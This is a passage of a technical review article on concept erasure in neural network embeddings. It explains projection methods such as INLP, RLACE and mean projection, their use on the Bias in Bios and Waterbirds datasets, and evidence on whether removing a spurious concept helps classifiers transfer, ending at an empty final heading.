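# Concept erasure from neural representations, and whether removing a concept makes classifiers transfer better

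## Embeddings, concepts and what it means for a classifier to transfer

Concept erasure is a family of methods for editing the vectors that a neural network computes from its inputs, so that classifiers of a given kind can no longer read a chosen property from them. The property, called a concept, is anything for which people have labels: the gender of the person in a biography, the depth of a sentence's syntax tree, the background of a photograph. *LEACE* (2023), the paper behind one of the standard methods, gives fairness and interpretability as its motives. An employer may want a classifier that does not depend on gender, and a researcher may remove a concept from a model to see how the model's behaviour changes. There is also a more practical hope, that a classifier fitted to the edited vectors will hold up better on data unlike its training data, because a misleading cue is no longer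 there to use. (In work on image generators, such as *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026), "concept erasure" means changing a model's parameters so that it stops producing certain content, which is a different task.)

### Embeddings, linear classifiers and probes

Most neural networks for classification consist of a long, complicated function followed by a very simple one. The complicated part turns an input x, such as a text or a picture, into an embedding z = f(x), which is a list of d numbers, where d is typically several hundred or a few thousand. The simple part is a linear classifier. It multiplies each number by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant to get the score w·z + b. The sign of the score determines which of two labels the input gets. Geometrically, z is a point in d-dimensional space and the weights w define a direction. The score depends only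 on how far along that direction the point lies, so moving the point at right angles to w doesn't change the score.

Such a simple last step works because training shapes the embedding to suit it. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) pointed out that the training loss directly pushes the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide them. They illustrated this with a picture of a lion next to a dump of raw computer code for the same lion. The code contains all the information in the picture, but only the picture is useful to a person trying to recognise a lion. They then fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of successive layers. In ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, the error of these classifiers fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last block. No layer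 can add information about the image, so the whole improvement came from making the existing information easier for a linear classifier to use.

Alain and Bengio called these small classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers, because they measure a network without changing it. A probe can predict labels other than the network's own. For example, one can fit a gender probe to the embeddings of a network trained to recognise professions, and if the probe does better than guessing, gender can be read from those embeddings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that probes have outperformed sparse autoencoders, a newer and popular unsupervised method, at detecting known concepts.

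Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish the formation of a representation (the concept is readable from the embedding) from its use (the output depends on it). An accurate probe is evidence only of formation. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review, notes that the experimenter also has to choose in advance which property to probe for. Erasure has the same limit, since it can remove only concepts that someone has labeled.

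### Concepts as directions

The linear subspace hypothesis, which *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) credits to Bolukbasi and colleagues' 2016 work, makes erasure look feasible. It holds that all of the information about a concept lies in a linear subspace (a line or plane through the origin, or a higher-dimensional analogue) of the embedding space. Everything else lies in the subspace's orthogonal complement, the directions at right angles to it. In word embeddings, for example, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the step from "man" to "woman", as though gender were a single direction.

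There is evidence that networks represent concepts linearly, but it is patchy. Lee and colleagues cite a set of word embeddings that scored 75% on analogy tests of the king-and-queen type but below 30% on a larger test. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so removing that circle would require deleting a plane rather than a single direction. The choice of concept matters too. In a network that had learned the board game Othello, linear probes for "black or white stone" were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my stone or yours" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity makes sense only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset.

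Erasing a concept before a linear classifier does not require the full hypothesis to hold. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, note that a final linear layer with two labels cannot use non-linear information about a concept. Removing the linearly readable information is therefore enough for that layer.

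### Spurious features and three kinds of shift

Image classifiers recognize a cow on an Alpine pasture more easily than a cow on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) reported that a commercial tagging service gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for a pasture picture but missed the animal in a picture by the sea. Grass is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training pictures but not after deployment. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formalizes this by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, and after deployment it carries none. Under this definition, a classifier that uses the grass makes no mistake by the standard of its training data. Holstege and colleagues use a different model, in which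 the background adds no information about the label once the animal's features are known, and they attribute the classifier's use of the background to the way networks learn.

Transfer is a classifier's accuracy on data from a different distribution than its training data. The distribution can change in several ways. In a domain shift, the topic, style or source changes. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs from ten wildlife cameras, then tested it on photographs from the same sites and from new sites in the same region, with the same species. The error was 19.06% at the original sites and 41.04% at the new ones.

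A generator shift arises when the task is to detect AI output and the model that produced the output changes. Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2024), in *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings*, test for both by training a detector on one domain, or on one generator's texts, and scoring it on each of the others. The two shifts can differ greatly in severity. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained RoBERTa, a standard text encoder, to sort texts into human, machine and mixed:

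| Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same domains and generators as in training | 93.7% |
| Unseen generator | 92.7% |
| Unseen domain | 72.7% |
| Unseen domain and generator | 67.7% |

The drop was far larger between whole benchmarks, where both usually change. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector trained on peer reviews caught 99.9% of the machine-written texts in its own benchmark but 3.4% of those in a mixed collection from ten domains. Shen and colleagues traced much of the poor performance on new topics to human texts that the detector labelled as machine-written with near certainty. The type of classifier also matters. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that tree-based detectors scored highest within a corpus, while linear ones generalised more consistently.

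The remaining shift occurs when the proportions of familiar cases change, even without a new source of data, so that the usual link between concept and label breaks. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the standard test for this shift, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. The two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A classifier could misclassify every bird in a group that small and lose little more than one percentage point of average accuracy.

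For this reason Sagawa and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all combinations of task label and concept value. On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is hair colour and the concept is gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Their remedy, group DRO, trains the whole network to minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 91.4%, a demanding figure for erasure to match. Both approaches need labels for the concept, but group DRO can change how the network produces embeddings, while most erasure methods edit the embeddings of a finished network.

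### What a projection removes

Take an embedding with only two numbers, the first encoding the background and the second the animal, and consider the point (3, 2). Let v = (1, 0) be the background direction. Projecting out v means subtracting from z its component along v:

z′ = z − (v·z)v

The point moves to (0, 2). A picture of the same animal against another background, say (−1, 2), also moves to (0, 2), so no classifier of any kind can now tell the two apart. If a concept occupies several directions, we represent them by unit vectors at right angles to each other, make these the columns of a matrix V, and compute z′ = (I − VVᵀ)z.

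The kernel of a projection is the set of directions that it sets to zero, here the horizontal axis. Its range is the subspace in which the output lies, here the vertical axis. The two are at right angles in this example, so the projection is orthogonal. An oblique projection with the same kernel could instead move each point horizontally onto a slanted line, such as the points (−t, t). Then (3, 2) and (−1, 2) would still merge, but at (−2, 2) instead of (0, 2). The kernel therefore determines which differences between inputs disappear, and the range determines where the remaining ones end up. The choice of range matters a good deal if the old classifier keeps its old weights. It matters less after refitting, which means training the final linear classifier again on the edited embeddings.

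Finding the right v is the hard part. One candidate is the weight vector of a single probe. Projecting it out disables that probe, but a new probe may still predict the concept from another direction. The stronger goal is linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier predicts the concept better than a constant guess.

### From adversaries to projections

Adversarial removal, which predates projection, builds the erasure into training. An encoder produces the embedding, one classifier learns the task from it, and a second network, the adversary, learns to predict the unwanted concept from it. The adversary is in effect a probe that keeps learning. A layer between the encoder and the adversary passes the embedding on unchanged but reverses the sign of the training signal on its way back, so the encoder changes in the direction that makes the adversary's predictions worse. Training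 appears to have succeeded once the adversary does no better than chance.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial training had removed a concept from an encoder's representations. They trained encoders to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race, using dialect as a proxy for race and balancing the data so that guessing gives 50% accuracy. The adversary ended at 49.0%. They then froze the encoder and trained a new network with the adversary's architecture on the same tweets, and it recovered race with 56.0% accuracy. Accuracy was 59.7% on tweets the encoder had never seen, and 63.1% when the main task was instead to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. Adversarial training had removed some information about race, since without an adversary the figures were 64.5% for sentiment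 and 71.5% for mentions. Larger adversaries and groups of adversaries helped inconsistently, and none removed all the information. Elazar and Goldberg's advice was "do not rely on the adversarial training". Chance-level accuracy shows only that one particular adversary can't recover the concept, and a newly trained network may still be able to.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) describes how many researchers then settled for the more tractable aim of defeating only linear classifiers. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local optimum, and a failed probe is therefore much better evidence of erasure than a failed adversary. The projection also acts on the embeddings of an already trained network, so the network doesn't need retraining.

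### Two questions, and the argument that joins them

Elazar and Goldberg train a fresh probe on the edited embeddings to test whether the concept is gone, and the result is always relative to the class of probes used. Only accuracy on the new domain, the new generator or the worst group shows whether the classifier does better elsewhere.

A simple argument suggests that if a spurious concept can be erased, classifiers should transfer better. The classifier fails on new data because it gives weight to the spurious concept. Once a projection has removed that concept, a refitted linear classifier can't use it and has to rely on the core features. Their relation to the label also holds in the new data, so accuracy there should rise. Each step is plausible but rests on an assumption.

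The argument first assumes that the concept caused the failure. A probe may be able to read a concept that the classifier doesn't use. In Elazar and Goldberg's balanced data, race had no correlation with sentiment, yet a probe could still read race from an encoder trained only on sentiment. A concept that does contribute to the failure may also be just one of several causes. When Beery and colleagues cropped their photographs to the animal, which removes most of the background, the error at new sites fell from 41.04% to 19.56%. The error at old sites also fell, from 19.06% to 8.14%, and the gap between old and new sites grew in relative terms. Lighting, distance and camera angle also differ between sites, and cropping doesn't remove those differences.

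The case for erasure also depends on being able to remove the concept without removing information the task needs. This becomes more doubtful as the spurious correlation gets stronger. Holstege and colleagues (2024) give the example of a probe for grassland that uses the cow's horns, so projecting out its direction also removes information about the cow. *MANCE* (Avitan, 2026), a recent method for non-linear erasure, is motivated by the same difficulty, that embeddings encode many concepts correlated with the target. The embedding must also contain the core features. Holstege and colleagues cite studies showing that networks trained on spuriously correlated data tend to learn both core and spurious features, but they stress that a network may also have mixed the two or dropped one.

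*LEACE* notes that guardedness keeps a model from using a concept only if the guarded class of classifiers is expressive enough relative to the model. Guarding against linear classifiers meets this condition if only a final linear layer follows the edit, but may not if non-linear layers follow. Wang and Lu (2026) report a related result in *Inference Dynamics*. They overwrote image classifiers' internal states at the location of a visual cue with states from a matched picture without the cue. In early layers this undid most of the cue's effect on the prediction, but in late layers it did little, because the cue's influence had already spread beyond its original location. The parallel is loose, since their edit covers regions of an image rather than directions in an embedding, but in their case too, removing a cue from one place did not end its influence.

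Finally, the projection is fitted on one dataset but has to work on another. If the new domain encodes the concept along a somewhat different direction, part of the concept will remain there, even if the training embeddings appeared free of it. Erasure also helps transfer only if the concept doesn't help predict the label in the new data. If gender and profession are linked as strongly in the new population as in the old, for example, a classifier without access to gender loses accuracy in both.

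## Removing gender from occupational biographies by repeated projection

A new probe may still detect a concept after a single probe has been projected out, so Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, repeated the projection until new probes failed. They called the method iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and tried it on a realistic problem, predicting people's professions from short biographies without using gender.

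### The INLP algorithm

INLP takes a set of embeddings and a concept label for each one. For a concept with two values it runs as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Compute P = I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw), the matrix that projects onto the null space of w, meaning all vectors at right angles to w.
3. Replace every embedding z by Pz. The probe now gives every input the same score.
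4. Train a new probe on the projected embeddings. If it still beats a constant guess, go back to step 2 with its weights.

Each new w is orthogonal to all the earlier ones, because gradient descent builds a probe's weights as a sum of multiples of the training embeddings, which have no component along the directions already removed. The rounds therefore combine into a single orthogonal projection, and n rounds remove at most n dimensions.

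Each round changes the distance between two embeddings by no more than their difference along w, so two embeddings that the probe scores as equally male stay the same distance apart. But this bound applies to only one round, and the changes add up over repeated rounds. *Shielded Representations* (2023), which proposes a rival method, notes that every projection shortens the embeddings and that enough projections shrink them to zero.

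### Why one probe is not enough

Suppose that embeddings have two coordinates, and that women's biographies average (1, 1) and men's average (−1, −1). Individual biographies are normally distributed around these averages, with a variance of 1 in the horizontal coordinate and 4 in the vertical. Because the vertical coordinate is noisier, the best linear probe gives it a quarter of the weight it gives the horizontal one, so w points along (4, 1). This probe classifies about 87% of biographies correctly. Projecting out (4, 1) moves the women's average to about (−0.18, 0.71) and the men's to (0.18, −0.71). The averages are now closer together, but a new probe still gets about 65% right. Projecting out (1, 1) instead, the direction from one average to the other, would have moved both averages to (0, 0) in one step.

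The best direction for predicting a concept is thus generally not the best one to remove. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues proved this for linear regression in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022). Let the rows of a matrix Z be the embeddings, shifted to average zero, and let c be the list of concept labels. A least-squares probe has weights w = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀc, while the one direction whose removal leaves linear regression unable to predict the concept is Zᵀc, the covariance between embeddings and labels. The factor (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ gives less weight to noisy coordinates, which helps prediction but turns w away from the direction to remove. With two groups, Zᵀc points along the difference between their means.

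INLP often uses support vector machines as its probes, which have another weakness. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) notes that such a probe sets its boundary mainly by the points at the edges of the two groups. It can ignore most of the points further inside, even though a later probe could use them.

Enough rounds of projection can stop a linear probe from recovering gender. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, to remove the distinction between words with male and female associations. A linear probe's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%. It was 54.4% after ten rounds, compared with 80.7% after removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the vector from "he" to "she". A small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds, which is expected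 because the method guards only against linear classifiers.

### The biographies

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) introduced the dataset in *Bias in Bios*. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. This gave 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They removed the opening sentence, which states the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. They inferred gender from pronouns, so the labels are binary. They used 65% of each occupation's biographies for training, 10% for validation and 25% for testing.

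De-Arteaga and colleagues measured bias by the gap in true positive rates between women and men. For surgeons, this is the share of female surgeons whom the classifier labels as surgeons, minus the same share for male surgeons. A classifier based on which words occur recognised 54.5% of the women and 71% of the men. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but only 11.6% of those correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on the classifier would have made the imbalance worse. Across occupations, the true positive rate tended to be higher for whichever gender was in the majority.

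Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the text narrowed the gaps with little loss of accuracy, but some large gaps remained. In a sample balanced by gender and occupation, classifiers could still identify gender from the cleaned text with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy, helped by words such as "husband" and "women". De-Arteaga and colleagues judged it infeasible to delete every word that correlates with gender, which is a good reason to edit the embeddings instead.

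### INLP on the biographies

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues used the 393,423 biographies that were still online and kept all the gendered words. They represented each biography in three ways: by word counts, by the sum of its FastText word vectors, and by the output of BERT, a pretrained text encoder that they did not train further. They ran 100 rounds of INLP on the word counts, 150 on the summed vectors and 300 on the BERT output, then refitted the profession classifier on the projected representations.

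They also changed the algorithm in one respect. A concept can be unreadable across a whole dataset but readable within part of it, for example among nurses, and fairness measures compare men and women within a profession. This is conditional leakage. To reduce it, they trained each round's probe only on biographies from one randomly chosen profession. The results were as follows, with the gap given as the root mean square over all 28 professions:

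| | Word counts | FastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession accuracy before | 78.2% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| Profession accuracy after | 80.1% | 73.0% | 75.2% |
| Gap before | 0.203 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| Gap after | 0.124 | 0.089 | 0.095 |

INLP roughly halved the gap for FastText and BERT but lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points. With BERT, the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.883 to 0.470. The gain in accuracy with word counts is doubtful, because Haghighatkhah and colleagues report 77.6% before INLP and 77.1% after it for the same set-up.

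This experiment measured fairness on data like the training data but did not test transfer. The training and test biographies came from the same web crawls, with the same mix of professions and no deliberate change in the share of women. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues list as a limitation that INLP assumes training and test data from the same distribution. Gender was therefore about as useful for predicting profession in testing as in training, which may explain some of the lost accuracy. Testing transfer would have required biographies from another source, or a population in which, say, most surgeons are women.

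The true positive rate for female surgeons is the accuracy of a single group, so the design resembles the group comparisons in Waterbirds. But the summary figure measures only differences between groups, and a gap can shrink either because the classifier recognises more female surgeons or because it recognises fewer male ones. Overall accuracy fell by five points, so some of the narrowing may have come from worse performance on the favoured gender.

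### RLACE: choosing the projection against the best probe

INLP trains a probe and then removes whatever direction the probe happened to use. RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), the method of *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, chooses the projection by how badly it hurts the best possible probe. It sets up a game over a probe w and a projection P that may remove only k dimensions:

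min over w, max over P, of Σ loss(cᵢ, w·Pzᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the concept label of example i and zᵢ is its embedding. The probe is optimized to minimize the loss and the projection to maximize it. Unlike the adversarial training that Elazar and Goldberg tested, the game leaves the encoder unchanged and allows only a linear edit of limited size.

The set of projections is awkward to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore searches a larger set that includes such averages. A projection gives each direction a weight of 0 (removed) or 1 (kept), while the larger set allows any weight from 0 to 1, as long as the sum of the weights stays fixed. The algorithm alternates between taking a small step to improve the probe and changing P slightly to make the probe worse. After each change to P, it moves P to the nearest matrix in the larger set. At the end,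 it rounds P to a true projection by removing the k directions with the lowest weights.

This alternation is not guaranteed to converge, and in practice the loss did not settle smoothly. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues therefore regularly froze P, trained a probe against it to convergence, and kept the version of P that gave the highest loss. This check matters because an adversary's accuracy during training can be misleading. When they trained BERT adversarially on the biographies for comparison, the adversary's accuracy fell below 55%, but new probes then recovered gender with more than 99% accuracy. Elazar and Goldberg had described a less extreme case of the same failure.

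One comparison of RLACE with INLP used BERT embeddings of the biographies, first compressed to 300 dimensions. Always guessing the more common gender would be 53.52% accurate.

| Method | Directions removed | Gender probe accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.32% | 79.14% | 0.145 |
| INLP | 1 | 98.98% | 79.09% | 0.137 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.21% | 71.94% | 0.099 |
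| RLACE | 1 | 52.48% | 78.86% | 0.109 |
| RLACE | 100 | 52.77% | 77.28% | 0.102 |

One round of INLP hardly changed the gender probe's accuracy, while removing a single direction chosen by RLACE reduced it to chance. "Null It Out" (2020) had concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, because INLP needs many rounds to remove it. The RLACE result suggests a simpler explanation, that each INLP probe is only partly aligned with the direction that encodes gender and so removes only part of it.

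A gap of 0.109 between men and women remained after the gender probe fell to chance accuracy. The effect was even smaller after BERT was fine-tuned on the profession task. Removing one direction with RLACE then reduced the gap from 0.123 to 0.117 and left accuracy at about 85%. One possible reason is conditional leakage, in which a probe trained on all professions together fails but gender can still be predicted within a single profession, such as surgeons.

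The number of professions may matter too. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, showed that a classifier with many labels can recover a linearly erased concept. For example, embeddings might form four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, with women at top right and bottom left and men in the other two. No straight line separates women from men, but a classifier with four labels can identify the quadrant and therefore the gender. After applying RLACE to the biographies, they constructed classifiers with four to eight labels whose outputs revealed gender almost completely. They designed these classifiers to reveal gender, and an ordinary profession classifier need not. In their tests on pairs of professions, the outputs of ordinary classifiers revealed little about gender.

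They also proved a limit for two-label tasks. If the data contain equal numbers of men and women and no linear probe beats chance by ε or more, the absolute difference between the shares of men and women who receive a given label, summed over both labels, is at most 4ε.

### Mean projection: one step without a probe

Haghighatkhah and colleagues replaced the probe with mean projection, which subtracts one group's average embedding from the other's and projects out the resulting direction. In the two-coordinate example above, that direction is (1, 1). A concept with n values requires n − 1 projections.

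On the GloVe vectors, one mean projection reduced a linear gender probe's accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach 50.51%. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also checked the three nearest neighbours of each of 40 randomly chosen words, most of them unrelated to gender. Mean projection changed 8 of these 120 neighbours, and the full 35 rounds of INLP changed 43.

INLP seemed to have one advantage over mean projection because it brought the similarities between word vectors closer to human judgements. On one standard test, INLP raised the correlation from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection raised it only to 0.385. But most of INLP's gain came between the 8th and 14th rounds, when the gender probe was already close to chance. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed one mean projection with 34 projections in random directions, the correlation averaged 0.478. The improvement therefore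 came mostly from having fewer dimensions rather than from removing gender. The same control is worth running whenever a classifier does better after erasure, because removing random directions might have helped just as much.

A probe can still predict gender better than chance after projection has made the two groups' means equal. Suppose that after the projection all women lie at 0, nine tenths of the men at −1 and the remaining tenth at 9. Both groups average 0, yet a cut-off at −0.5 classifies 95% of people correctly if the groups are equally large. When the means are equal, no linear classifier beats a constant guess on average loss, such as squared error, but accuracy can still be high if outliers pull a group's mean away from most of its members. Haghighatkhah and colleagues offer a variant based on medians that guarantees a minimum number of errors, but it is too slow for embeddings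 with hundreds of dimensions.

Equal group means have nevertheless become the standard criterion for linear erasure, and LEACE meets it with the smallest possible edit. Even the non-linear method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) can start with a LEACE step, because the way it matches the groups does not guarantee equal means.

### Rank and damage

On the biographies, Haghighatkhah and colleagues used 28 mean projections, one per profession, whereas INLP had used 100 to 300 rounds. Profession accuracy was slightly higher with mean projection, at 75.6% against 73.6% for FastText and 75.2% against 74.7% for BERT. The gender gap was similar for FastText (0.092 against 0.103), but INLP reduced it further for BERT, to 0.065 against roughly 0.085, so the extra rounds may have improved fairness in that case.

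The number of directions removed does not fully explain the loss of accuracy. In the comparison on compressed BERT embeddings, INLP and RLACE each removed 100 of 300 dimensions, but profession accuracy fell by 7.2 points with INLP and by 1.9 with RLACE. INLP's directions evidently carried more information about professions, as expected if its later probes had partly learned to predict profession instead of gender. In an experiment on tweets, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues varied how closely the author's race was tied to sentiment. INLP lowered sentiment accuracy by one point when the two were unrelated, but by 17 points when 80% of the positive tweets came from one group and 80% of the negative tweets from the other.

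A recent result also suggests that erasure does damage mainly because the concept and the task overlap. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) transforms the embeddings before applying an existing erasure method, so that erasing the concept removes less of the task information. This step raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21.89 points and left about as much of the concept readable as erasure alone did.

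## When the probe learns the task instead of the concept

INLP damaged sentiment classification of tweets far more when sentiment and race were closely linked, presumably because its probes had partly learned sentiment. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that a probe can learn the task even when it doesn't need the task to predict the concept. The argument applies to both INLP and adversarial training, since both use a trained classifier to find the concept. It also casts doubt on amnesic probing, a popular method that uses INLP to find out which concepts a model relies on.

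### Why a perfect probe still uses the task

A gender probe will naturally pick up profession if profession helps with biographies whose gender is otherwise unclear. Kumar and colleagues ruled out this motive by assumption. They divided each embedding into concept features, which change when the concept changes in the input, and task features, which do not. They then assumed three things:

- The two sets of features occupy separate coordinates of a frozen embedding.
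- The concept features alone allow a linear classifier to predict the concept perfectly.
- Among the examples nearest to that classifier's boundary, the task features also separate the concept labels.

Only the last assumption involves a correlation between task and concept, and it may concern just a handful of examples.

The probe in the proof is a max-margin classifier, which separates the two labels with the flat boundary farthest from the nearest example. Support vector machines work this way, and logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if trained long enough. Under the three assumptions, and with embeddings centred on zero, the max-margin probe always gives some weight to the task features. If there is only one concept feature, the last assumption is necessary as well as sufficient.

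Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a plane that has profession on one axis and gender on the other. Suppose that nurses have a profession value of 1 and surgeons −1, that women have positive gender values and men negative ones, and that the data contain six equally common kinds of biography:

| Biographies | Position (profession, gender) | Position after one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurses, weakly gendered text | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
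| Female nurses, strongly gendered text | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) |
| Female surgeons | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Male surgeons, weakly gendered text | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Male surgeons, strongly gendered text | (−1, −3) | (1, −1) |
| Male nurses | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

A probe that uses only the gender axis, with w = (0, 1), classifies everyone correctly. The examples nearest the boundary are the weakly gendered ones, at a distance of 1, and all of these are female nurses or male surgeons. If we rotate w towards the profession axis by an angle θ, so that w = (sin θ, cos θ), their distance becomes cos θ + sin θ. For a small angle (in radians), the cosine falls by about θ²/2 but the sine rises by about θ, so a slight rotation always increases the distance. Female surgeons and male nurses move closer to the boundary, but they started farther away. The best angle is 45 degrees, where the margin is 1.41.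 The max-margin probe therefore gives profession as much weight as gender, although gender alone was enough for perfect accuracy.

The general proof uses the same trade-off in any number of dimensions. It also works with the roles reversed, so a task classifier trained this way can give weight to a spurious concept even when the task features suffice. This is one possible reason classifiers use spurious features.

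### Mixing and shrinking

INLP projects out this probe's direction, (1, 1), which moves the biographies to the positions in the last column of the table. The new profession coordinate is half the difference between the old profession and gender values, so it now depends on gender. Before the projection, a profession classifier that used only the first coordinate was perfectly accurate and did not depend on gender. With the same weights, it now labels the strongly gendered women as surgeons and the strongly gendered men as nurses, whatever their profession. The weakly gendered nurses and surgeons all move to the same point.

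Refitting the classifier doesn't fix this. All six kinds of biography now lie on one line, in the order male nurses, male surgeons, the merged group, female nurses, female surgeons. No single cut-off classifies more than four of the six kinds correctly. Gender, which the projection should have removed, is still readable for the four kinds outside the merged group.

In general, let ŵ be the probe's weights scaled to length 1, with a task part ŵₘ and a concept part ŵₚ. One round of INLP changes the task features zₘ to

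zₘ′ = zₘ − (ŵₘ·zₘ + ŵₚ·zₚ)ŵₘ

The term ŵₚ·zₚ mixes concept information into the task features, and a matching term mixes task information into the concept features. Later rounds that remove the concept therefore remove task information too. They can't reverse the mixing, because a projection permanently discards a direction. If a probe used only task features, which Kumar and colleagues consider very unlikely, the first round would damage the task features and leave the concept features untouched.

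The embeddings also shrink with each round, and enough rounds reduce them to zero. INLP is supposed to stop long before that, once no probe beats a constant guess. But if task and concept are correlated, the task features themselves predict the concept better than guessing, so INLP doesn't stop until it has removed them too. On real text encoders, the embeddings shrank but didn't reach zero. Kumar and colleagues suggest that some of the embeddings' content was unrelated to the concept, so the probes didn't use it.

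### Classifiers that needed no repair

Trained networks may not satisfy these assumptions, so Kumar and colleagues ran INLP on four datasets without imposing them. They first trained "clean" classifiers on examples that all had the same concept value, so the classifiers could not learn to use the concept. A sound removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged.

| Dataset | Task | Concept | Training data for the clean classifier |
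|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Negation words in the second sentence | Pairs without negation words |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Tweets by women |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the sentiment positive? | Author's race, inferred from wording and location | Tweets labelled as by white authors |
| Synthetic-Text | Does the text contain number words? | Length of the text | Texts of one length |

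MultiNLI is a standard collection of sentence pairs, in which words such as "nobody" and "never" are more common in contradictions. Each synthetic text was a string of ten random words, and Kumar and colleagues lengthened some of the texts by adding the word "pad" ten times. They fine-tuned RoBERTa for the three real datasets and used summed GloVe vectors for the synthetic one.

They then froze the encoder and the classifier and ran INLP on data with different values of κ, the share of examples whose task and concept labels agree. In MultiNLI, for example, the labels agree when a contradictory sentence pair contains a negation word or a non-contradictory pair contains none. A κ of 0.5 means the labels are uncorrelated, and a κ of 1 means each label determines the other.

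INLP reduced the MultiNLI classifier to chance accuracy at every κ above 0.5. On both tweet datasets, accuracy fell below 60%. On the synthetic texts, it eventually fell to 50% at every κ, and faster when κ was higher. This took no more than about twenty projections. The results were similar with BERT in place of RoBERTa.

The probes' accuracy explains the damage. Before the first projection, a negation probe was right about half the time at a κ of 0.5, as expected if the embedding contains no information about negation. At higher values of κ, its accuracy rose in line with κ because it was predicting negation from whether the sentences contradicted each other. Probes also relied more on the task as κ rose in a test on synthetic text where there was a concept to erase, which a probe detected with about 94.5% accuracy at a κ of 0.5.

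On the biographies, by contrast, 300 rounds of INLP lowered profession accuracy with BERT by less than six points. Ravfogel and colleagues had trained each round's probe within a single profession to reduce conditional leakage. This also keeps the probe from using differences between professions. Kumar and colleagues trained INLP's probes on both task labels together, and restricted probes to one label only to get a clean standard for comparison. The experiments also differ in other ways, such as the number of classes and the fine-tuning of the encoder, so probe training may not explain the whole contrast.

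Even when INLP is stopped as soon as task accuracy drops, the mixing that the theory predicts can leave a classifier that depends more on the concept than before. On synthetic text, Kumar and colleagues changed the length of inputs and measured how much the predicted probability moved. At a κ of 0.8, accuracy first dropped in the seventh round. By then, changing the length moved the predicted probability by about 25%, although the original classifier had been trained to ignore length.

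### The spuriousness score

With real text, one usually can't change the concept and leave everything else alone. Kumar and colleagues therefore proposed a spuriousness score based on the minority examples, those whose task and concept labels disagree. If a classifier has accuracy A on these examples and a clean classifier has accuracy A*, the score is

ψ = |1 − A/A*|

For example, a classifier that gets 60% of minority-group examples right, compared with 80% for a clean classifier, scores 0.25. A probe's score is calculated the same way, with the task and concept swapped. The measure resembles worst-group accuracy, but it pools the minority groups and compares accuracy on them with that of a clean classifier. On synthetic text with noisy labels, its correlation with the measured change in probability was 0.83 or 0.95, depending on the amount of noise.

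The score can't fully distinguish reliance on a concept from general damage. A classifier reduced to random guessing would score about 0.38 against the same 80% standard, even though it uses no concept. The changes in predicted probability are therefore better evidence that INLP introduced a dependence on the concept.

### An adversary at chance

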